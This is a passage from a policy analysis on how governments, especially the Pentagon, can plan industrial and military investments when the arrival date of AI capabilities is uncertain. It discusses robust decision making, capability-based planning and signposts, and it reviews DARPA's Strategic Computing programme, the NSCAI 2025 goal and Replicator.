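For example, if the AI arrives and the early design works, staging costs 6.3 and building now would have cost 2, so the regret of staging is 4.3. Staging has the smallest worst-case regret in the table, and this comparison doesn't require any probabilities.

But the result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds one in which the early design works and the signpost comes too late, staging costs 10.3 and building now costs 2. Staging then has a regret of 8.3, so building now becomes the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most vulnerable when the scenarios are not diverse enough. They also warn that minimising the largest regret can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, which is one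 reason they want people to examine the failures instead of leaving the choice to a formula.

They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and found no fixed strategy that was robust. The strategy they eventually preferred set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the costs became too high. Like the staged factory, it consists of a modest first step and a rule for deciding the next one. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis was not detailed enough to support real policy, so it is evidence only that the method can be carried out.

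Researchers have since applied robust decision making to defence planning. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) used it to test alternative mixes of aircraft munitions against many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of military campaigns. An analyst could add the arrival date of an AI capability to such a model as one more uncertainty. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) concluded that methods of this kind were the most suitable for guiding the Air Force's investments. Both studies come from RAND, which developed the method, so an independent comparison with ordinary planning would be more persuasive.

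Lempert and colleagues also admit that officials can pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice, hoping that the problem will solve itself or become somebody else's. Saying that they are waiting for a signpost can make doing nothing look respectable. One check is whether the government has paid for the first stage, because a plan without that spending (the 0.3 in the factory example) is just waiting.

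### Capability-based planning

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do rather than from a particular war. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) set out how the Pentagon could adopt it. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) follows Davis in defining it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. The report argues that the main fault of older Pentagon analysis was its reliance on single scenarios, rather than its attention to threats.

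Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to AI crises. They use "capability", called "response capability" here, to mean an action that a government can take on a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI model. They choose three yes-or-no questions for each of four classes of threat, which are loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For cyberattack, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated among a few actors, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers to three questions can combine in eight ways, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each combination.

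The grid is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. American emergency planners once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The choice of questions can still bias a grid, but outsiders can at least see the questions.

A rater then takes one response capability and one scenario and judges whether the capability

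- is applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it;
- is deployable in time by a competent government that has made no special preparation;
- is necessary, meaning that nothing else could realistically replace it;
- has negligible, partial or major effectiveness;
- has low, significant or severe side effects.

A government chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each response capability satisfies it, rather than combining the answers into a single score.

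| Decision rule | What a response capability must be |
|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Highly effective, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, with low side effects |
| No substitute | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst case | Necessary and at least partly effective in a scenario that threatens human existence |

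In the pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds, a government could begin before agreeing on probabilities or how much risk to accept. However, the rules give similar results partly because four of the five require at least partial effectiveness. Under the rule that requires major effectiveness, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while the share for containing deployed AI systems rose to 32 per cent.

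The larger problem is the small number of ratings, all of which came from the team itself. They covered only 13 of 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. The full exercise would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 pairs with up to five judgments each. Mengesha and colleagues describe their ratings as underpowered and treat the rankings as tentative. The pilot is best read as a demonstration of the procedure, and its rankings should not influence a budget.

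An industrial planner could reuse the grid with different questions, such as whether the AI arrives before a new factory could be ready, whether a rival has it first, and whether the war is long. The planner would rate preparations, such as extra motor capacity or a reserve of infrared detectors, instead of crisis responses. The most useful judgment would probably be whether each can be deployed without preparation, because it separates what suppliers can provide after the AI arrives from what they must start beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show when a government should invest, so a planner who has used it to list the things worth having still needs something like the factory calculation to decide which to buy now.

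### Preparing for early dates

Sarma and colleagues argue for giving early arrival dates extra weight. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If governments prepare in the 2020s and the AI arrives only in 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and ways of tracking progress, all of which are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues compare this with planning for a war over Taiwan, which the Pentagon does without first agreeing on how likely the war is.

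They also give the case against precaution. Money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for present problems. Rules written too early can burden small firms more than large ones and discourage an unknowable amount of research. These harms are spread out and delayed, so they attract less attention than an imagined disaster. Taken to extremes, the argument from asymmetric costs can justify almost any precaution. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion, so an official who wants a $2 billion factory can always justify it by proposing a loss of that size.

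The case for planning around early dates is much stronger for testing staff than for a production line, because the staff can switch to whatever model appears next, while the line may have no other use.

Very early dates can be a reason not to build a factory. If the AI is demonstrated next year, the 48-month plant from the earlier example will be too late. A planner who takes early dates seriously should spend more on quick measures, such as patching software and stockpiling materials, and should justify the plant by the chance that the demonstration is at least two and a half years away. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that many institutions would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines.

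### What an investment displaces

Sarma and colleagues recommend separating investments that depend on a date from those that are valuable whatever the date. The second group, they say, includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They also want governments to support research, computing infrastructure and training continuously, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

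It is reasonable to prefer investments that are valuable on any date, but a planner may still need a forecast to decide whether they are the best use of the money. Suppose $1 billion spent on electricity for military data centres is worth $1.5 billion if the AI arrives and $1.1 billion if it does not, while the same money would buy interceptors worth $1.3 billion in both cases. The electricity is worth more than it costs either way, but it is the better purchase only if the AI has more than an even chance of arriving.

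The official proposing the data centre does not have to mention the interceptors, so they are easy to overlook. Some investments also use up workers or materials that more money cannot quickly replace. The pairings below are judgments rather than findings.

| Investment | Use if the AI is late | What it may displace |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to test AI models | Testing the AI already in service | Specialists who would otherwise build or maintain systems |
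| Electricity for data centres | Supplying military bases and civilians | Transformers and electricians that shipyards also need |
| Reserve of permitted magnets | Motors for piloted drones | Magnets for this year's drones, if output cannot grow |
| Extra motor capacity | Piloted drones and commercial customers | Money for interceptors |
| Range for trials under jamming | Testing piloted drones and radios | Land, radio frequencies and troops' training time |

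Testing staff compare well with the other options because they cost little next to a factory and are useful immediately. The value of the magnet reserve depends on whether producers outside China can increase output. If they can, a purchase of six tonnes may encourage them to do so. If they cannot, the government will be taking magnets from the drone makers it is trying to help, and it would do better to fund new magnet production first.

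Adopting AI quickly can displace evaluation even when money is available. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities, specialist staff or legal advice. They argue that operators will stop trusting a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. If so, adopting a model quickly may be less useful than adopting it a few months later. They offer little direct evidence that operators are already working around models, but the Switchblade drone's poor performance under jamming in Ukraine illustrates how limited testing can lead to problems in the field.

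### Choosing and declaring signposts

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND method for the US Army, describes how to choose signposts. Planners write down the assumptions on which a plan depends and identify which could fail within the planning period. For each of these, they look for an event that would indicate that the assumption was becoming less safe. The event should be unambiguous and hard to fake.

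Few events give planners both clear and early warning that an assumption is failing. One assumption the Army examined was that the United States would remain the main keeper of international peace. Dewar and colleagues thought that even if the United Nations intervened in three of the next four conflicts, it would still be unclear whether that assumption had failed. Technology gave clearer signs, because rivals demonstrate new systems before fielding them, and the time this usually takes gives a rough schedule. But the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war still came as a surprise, and Dewar and colleagues conclude that where surprise is possible, some preparation has to begin at once.

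Good signposts can be qualitative. When the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, it worried that a friendlier Soviet Union would sell more cheap gas to Europe. Its planners identified the politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. The strategist Peter Schwartz tells this story in a book, and books are more likely to include signposts that worked than ones that failed. An intelligence agency could still use a similar signpost by watching which engineers a rival's navy recruits.

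Someone also has to declare when an AI signpost has been reached. The developer usually knows first, but a declaration may bring restrictions on its product. A contractor waiting for an order wants an early declaration, while a budget official may want a late one. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers publish substantially different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. It would be sensible for a tester with no stake in the order to declare that the signpost has been reached, and for the Pentagon's acquisition chief to decide what to buy.

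Officials acting in good faith can still disagree about whether a signpost has been reached. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Officials would have to agree on how often it must succeed and whether test results count or only real work does. Naam compared METR's tests with OpenAI's internal work and found a gap large enough to put the two about 20 months apart. One official could therefore declare the signpost reached nearly two years before another, even if both applied the definition correctly. Officials should settle such details before anyone knows whose budget will benefit.

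Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans but warn against "trip wires" that would set off a strategic response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

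A good counterargument is that if every signpost leads only to a meeting, officials can postpone the decision again, and suppliers have no firm basis for investment. AI developers' own commitments to act at set thresholds are not a reassuring precedent. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

How much a signpost should trigger automatically depends on what it measures. If a drone passes a test under jamming, the buyer knows that it does what the contract requires, and an automatic order is reasonable. A high score on a general AI benchmark doesn't show which weapon will matter or who will have it, so the automatic step should be small, such as a review within a month and money for permits and trials. In the factory example, the government could make the 0.3 automatic and have people decide on the 2 after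 looking at the circumstances.

### Making a signpost early enough

Dewar and colleagues offer a short test for whether a preparation can wait. If there will be warning that an assumption is failing, and the warning leaves enough time for the preparation to take effect, the planner can wait for it. If there will be no warning, the planner can wait only if starting after the assumption has failed would be soon enough. Otherwise, the preparation is a candidate for starting now.

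Drones that take a year to deliver pass this test, but the 48-month plant fails because its signpost has to come 30 months before the demonstration. The planner therefore can't use the demonstration as the signpost for the plant and has to find an earlier, weaker sign.

METR's recent trend, in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 123 days, shows how weak the early evidence for building a plant can look. At that rate, AI would take about two and a half years to go from 12-hour tasks, the level Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, to 2,000-hour projects. If a plant took that long to build and had to be ready for AI that could complete such projects, work would have had to start at the 12-hour level. It would have been hard to persuade a finance official that a model able to complete tasks less than 1 per cent of the required length was a reason to build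 a factory.

A planner can deal with this by releasing a little more money at each of a series of signposts, so that the weakest evidence supports only the cheapest step. Alternatively, the government can shorten the part of the project that follows the signpost. If permits, a site and a tested design took 18 of the plant's 48 months, paying for them now would leave 30 months of work after the signpost, so the signpost could come 12 months before the demonstration. That still requires a forecast, but if the length of task AI can complete doubles every 123 days, it would by then have reached about an eighth of the required length, which makes the forecast much easier to defend.

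### Whether preparation provokes rivals

A rival that sees the United States building factories for an AI-related weapon may speed up its own programme. Direct evidence on this is scarce, and the closest I found is an analogy from Dewar and colleagues. Someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to gain a head start may invite the attack. They conclude that planners may sometimes have to develop precautions that carry this risk in complete secrecy, or avoid them until other efforts are clearly failing.

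The worry is more plausible for some AI preparations than for others. A government that proposes limits on autonomous submarines while ordering a yard to build them gives its rival a reason to doubt the proposal. A rival can also learn from a public list of signposts which capabilities the United States fears most and how much progress the rival could show without causing a reaction. A rival might retaliate through the supply chain too. China, for example, could respond to an American magnet reserve by restricting exports before the reserve is full.

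The first reason to prepare visibly is deterrence. A rival that expects quick success from a new weapon may reconsider if it sees that the United States can already replace its losses. Lempert and colleagues note that appearing inflexible can sometimes force concessions, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who plainly will not swerve makes the other swerve. The tactic is dangerous because if both drivers use it, they collide.

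Secrecy would also make industrial preparation harder. A company needs a contract it can show to its bank, Congress debates the budget largely in public, and anyone can photograph a new factory. Mengesha and colleagues considered a similar objection to publishing gaps in a government's ability to respond to AI crises, but decided that the benefits were greater, partly because an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. Rivals may also already be moving as fast as they can, in which case American restraint would gain nothing.

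The factory example gives some idea of how large the reaction would have to be to change the decision. If early staged work were visible and raised the probability of the rival's AI arriving from 0.3 to 0.4, staging would cost 2.7 instead of 2.1. Staging would still be cheaper than doing nothing and leaving the probability at 0.3, unless it raised the probability above 0.45. The same rise from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the cost of building now from 3.5 to 4.0. If building now instead deterred the rival and cut the probability to 0.2, it would cost 3.0, still more than staging. These sums leave out the wider harm of an arms race, which could exceed the cost of any factory.

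Permits, magnets and motors are unlikely to alarm a rival much, because the armed forces and commercial firms already need them. A production line for a new long-range autonomous weapon is more likely to, so the government should ask its diplomats and intelligence analysts how the rival would probably react before it signs the contract.

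## What happened when defence programmes set dates for AI

American defence officials have set several dates for military AI, and three of them have passed. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, scheduled a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle and two other AI systems for the early 1990s. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years. None of these goals seems to have been fully met on time, but late AI was the main reason only in the first case.

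### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The original plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes three systems. A land vehicle would cross up to 50 kilometres of country without a driver, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, and report what it found. A pilot's assistant would understand spoken orders and watch over the aircraft's systems. A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group would predict the enemy's moves, suggest responses and explain its reasoning. All three needed AI that did not yet exist, so DARPA also set dates for the underlying skills. These are its goals for vision and speech:

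| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Matching landmarks to a map in simple terrain | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise |
| 1989 | None | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise |
| 1990 | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | None |
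| 1992 | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 10,000 words from any speaker, in moderate noise |

According to the Good Science Project, DARPA set many of its benchmarks to suit the three applications, so they were partly requirements rather than predictions. The predictions came from people who hoped to do the research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, describes how DARPA's computing chief, Robert Kahn, asked experts, most of whom DARPA already funded, how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money. For the vehicle, another official, Clint Kelly, thought the researchers' estimates too cautious and raised them by about 20 per cent. When the researchers objected, he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it too easy.

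The dates also depended on a new kind of computer. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional machines ran 30 to 40 million. It expected conventional machines to get at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. At 25 per cent, reaching 10 billion from 40 million would have taken about 25 years, so the vehicle needed machines that split the work among many processors. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA put the requirement at a trillion operations a second, at least ten times as many.

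Software was another large gap. One university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, which is 15,000 times faster.

DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years, and Roland and Shiman put the extra spending on computer research over the whole decade at $1 billion. The vehicle took a small part of this money. In August 1984, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the $10.6 million contract to build it.

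At first the vehicle passed its public tests. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of paved road at 3.5 km/h. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country on a route it had chosen itself. That November it reached the required 20 km/h on a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins. A planner who extrapolated the two road speeds would have expected 60 km/h by the middle of 1989.

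The speeds were a poor guide to the vehicle's progress because its vision worked only in some conditions. Glare from the low autumn sun, shadows, asphalt repairs and dirt on the road all confused it. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that it was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a test bed for researchers, but few of them used it, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

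The main error was overestimating the technology. DARPA stopped work four years before its last vision deadline, so nobody tested that goal directly, but the evidence suggests it was out of reach. As late as 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone every outdoor setting. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly concludes that many of the programme's goals were premature, although it relies largely on their account.

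DARPA made the problem worse by starting the vehicle and the research meant to supply it at the same time, and then adding a demonstration six months before the first planned one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was to write vision software for one of the new computers, did not get its contract until three months after that added demonstration. Martin Marietta had to use parts it could buy immediately, and it ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of the later demonstrations. That left little time to try the experimental software that the vehicle was supposed to prove. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for such a vehicle, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and white.

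The dates had some benefits. Kelly used the demonstrations to keep Congress and the press interested, and Martin Marietta and the universities gradually learned to work together. Kahn had wanted to fund research without tying it to particular products, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, could more easily persuade Congress to fund robot vehicles than faster processors. Without the dates, the programme might have received much less money.

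Other parts of the programme did better. Speech recognition met its numerical goals, partly because computers got faster, and went into the pilot's assistant, which the Air Force helped to fund. Roland and Shiman consider naval battle management the most successful of the original applications. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters used the test version as a working system and helped DARPA improve it. The Navy's involvement from the start was probably as important as the technology, since the Army was not similarly involved in its vehicle.

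The spending also left behind parallel computers, a service that quickly turned researchers' chip designs into working chips, and people who knew how to build robot vehicles. Carnegie Mellon had built its own test van, Navlab, with programme money. A successor did reach the forecast speed in the 1990s, driving at 100 km/h, but it did so on the highway and with neural networks, a technique to which DARPA's plan had given little weight. A factory built in 1988 to make the original vehicle's computers would probably have been obsolete.

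Roland and Shiman's account deserves some caution. DARPA commissioned it, argued with them over who would control the findings, and stopped funding it before they finished. They never got complete access to the agency's records, though they found many documents in the homes of former staff. Their technical details about the vehicle are specific and often unflattering to several parties, so a simple grudge is unlikely to explain their conclusions.

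### An AI-ready Pentagon by 2025

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) set 2025 as the year by which the Pentagon should be "AI-ready". The commission warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted (Marine Corps Times, 2021).

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as troops having basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* adds AI-enabled business practices, and asks the Pentagon to make existing programmes work with a common digital system by 2025 wherever possible. The Commission wanted performance goals for digital readiness and a design for a network linking all the services by the end of 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair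 Letter* sets the same 2025 deadline for the intelligence agencies and describes the government as "a long way" from ready.

This date was set for an organisation and did not depend on any particular advance in AI. It was based on a forecast about rivals. According to the *Final Report Executive Summary*, American forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years if they did not adopt AI faster. That is a reason to hurry, but it points to 2031 and does not include an estimate of how long the Pentagon would need to train its people and connect its systems.

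The Commission also cited General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress in 2017 that he expected the United States to lose its ability to project power within five years. The Commission treated such warnings as conditional on existing trends continuing, so they are hard to judge. Taken literally, Dunford's was wrong, since American forces struck Iran on a large scale in 2026, though those strikes are little evidence of how a war with China would go. China's best open models were also still some months behind the leading American ones in late 2026, five years into the Commission's decade.

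To support the goal, the Commission wanted at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development, compared with the roughly $1.5 billion the Pentagon was spending on core AI. It warned that its spending estimates had large margins of error because the source data was poor. Congress sets the Pentagon's budget, so the Commission could only recommend the money.

The definition of readiness contains no numbers, so nobody can say exactly how far short the Pentagon fell. Evidence from around the deadline suggests that it had access to good AI but had not finished the foundations. It had a contract for Anthropic's models by July 2025. But in the first half of 2026, it still had to complete a standard method for assessing models, its office for responsible AI was short of staff, and the President was asking for a plan to provide enough computing power.

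None of this measures the digital skills of ordinary troops. Some of the work is also new because AI improved so much after 2021, and the Commission could hardly have specified how to test a frontier model that did not exist. But a department with a common digital system and trained staff would have found the new models easier to adopt. The error therefore seems to have been mainly organisational. AI progressed fast enough for the Pentagon to use it by 2025, but the Pentagon took longer to prepare than the Commission had hoped.

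### Replicator

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. She wanted to counter China's military build-up by fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon gave the programme about $500 million in fiscal 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Hicks's date was mostly a forecast of how quickly the Pentagon could choose systems and companies could make them, and meeting it did not require a breakthrough in AI. In November 2024, for example, The Washington Times reported that the programme had chosen two drones for the Army that were already on the commercial market.

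In December 2024 Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, still expected the programme to provide thousands of systems within eight months (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*). It had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The exact figure is classified (The Washington Times, November 2025).

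Several outlets give the figure of "hundreds", but they are not all independent. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) and Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025) both took it from T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until early summer 2025. The Congressional Research Service also reported hundreds rather than thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Allen had good reason to give the highest number he could, so the true total is unlikely to be much larger.

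Allen nevertheless considered the mission accomplished. He pointed out that thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left. But Replicator had promised to field the drones by its target date, and it missed that date, though the contracts show that it had the money for many of the drones it had not fielded.

Allen's remarks suggest that production was the immediate constraint, but the Pentagon has published too little to confirm this. DefenseScoop reports that even members of Congress had trouble getting information, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the secrecy could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed the programme's costs and capabilities properly.

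Slow selection probably contributed. The Pentagon announced the second group of systems in November 2024, with nine months of the original 24 left. A company making 1,000 drones would have to build 111 a month to finish in that time, instead of 42 a month over the full two years. The new group also included software to make the other systems more autonomous and resilient, according to an announcement on U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website, so the Pentagon was still choosing the software that would link the drones 15 months into the programme.

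Deliveries from the first of the later Gauntlet competitions were also behind schedule, but they show that American companies can make thousands of simple drones within months. Replicator's systems were probably much more complex. If its fiscal 2024 money had bought 3,000 of them, each would have cost about $167,000, compared with $5,000 for a drone in the first Gauntlet. The Gauntlet drones also have human pilots, so they require much less integration.

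According to The Washington Times, supporters say Replicator's more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. The Gauntlets' faster orders are consistent with such a change, but they are weak evidence that Replicator caused it, because a different administration started the Gauntlets and had its own reasons to do so because of the war in Ukraine.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

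In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase of Replicator to buy defences against drones (MeriTalk). Later events are poorly documented. According to an unsigned Konrad Defense article, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the attack drones, and Joint Interagency Task Force 401 took over the defences and made its first purchase, two drone interceptors, in January 2026. The article is off by about a year on the time since Replicator's launch, so its details need confirmation.

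On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is partly meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

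The command could help with some of Replicator's problems, because a single senior officer could decide which drones the services need and make sure that units train with them. It would not by itself produce motors, batteries or permitted magnets. Like the Commission's date, the command's launch date applies to an organisation, so the Pentagon could meet it without fielding any additional drones.

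### Where the errors lay

The three cases went wrong at different points. This table gives a judgement for each, and the one for Replicator is the least certain because so much about the programme is secret.

| Case | Technology | Production | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing's vehicle | Main error: vision was unreliable outdoors | Never reached | Demonstrations came before the research, and the Army was not involved |
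| AI-ready by 2025 | Ahead of what the goal required | Minor | Main error: testing, staffing and infrastructure took too long |
| Replicator | Usable drones existed, but linking them was harder | Probably the main error | Late selection left little time to build |

Only DARPA's programme would have benefited much from a better AI forecast. If DARPA had expected reliable outdoor vision to take another decade or more, it could have kept funding the research and put off the vehicle. It could also have achieved much of this without a date, by making the vehicle contract depend on vision software passing a test in poor light. Replicator would have benefited more from a forecast of monthly deliveries than from any AI timeline. The Commission needed an estimate of how long large organisations take to train staff and connect old systems.

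Kumar's prediction is also a reason for caution about short-range forecasts, which are usually dependable. It looked only eight months ahead and came from an official who could see the contracts, but officials responsible for meeting a date may not be the best people to predict whether they will. DARPA had the same difficulty in 1983, when it got its dates from researchers who wanted its funding.

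### How much three cases can show

Three missed dates are too few to estimate how often such programmes fail. Even if these programmes were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 63 per cent, because three failures in a row would then still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.37³). They are not a random sample, because they are famous partly for their ambitious, public goals, and historians would be less likely to study a modest programme that delivered on time. One faster programme produced the LUCAS attack drone, which went quickly from contract to combat.

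The cases also differ because one was a research programme, one a set of recommendations and one a purchase, so "missing the date" means something different for each. All three involved the Pentagon, and its habits may explain the outcomes as much as anything about AI does. Ukraine approves drones much faster than the Pentagon, and production may be easier for China's industry, which may also have problems that outsiders do not see.

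A few cases can, however, disprove a general rule. Replicator shows that usable technology and a firm deadline do not guarantee equipment on time, and the vehicle shows that a project can pass its scheduled demonstrations and still be far from its goal. Two more dates fall in 2027, one for the Autonomous Warfare Command in October and one for Britain's promised "digital targeting web", which would add a case from another country. Both governments could make those cases more informative by publishing their criteria for success beforehand.
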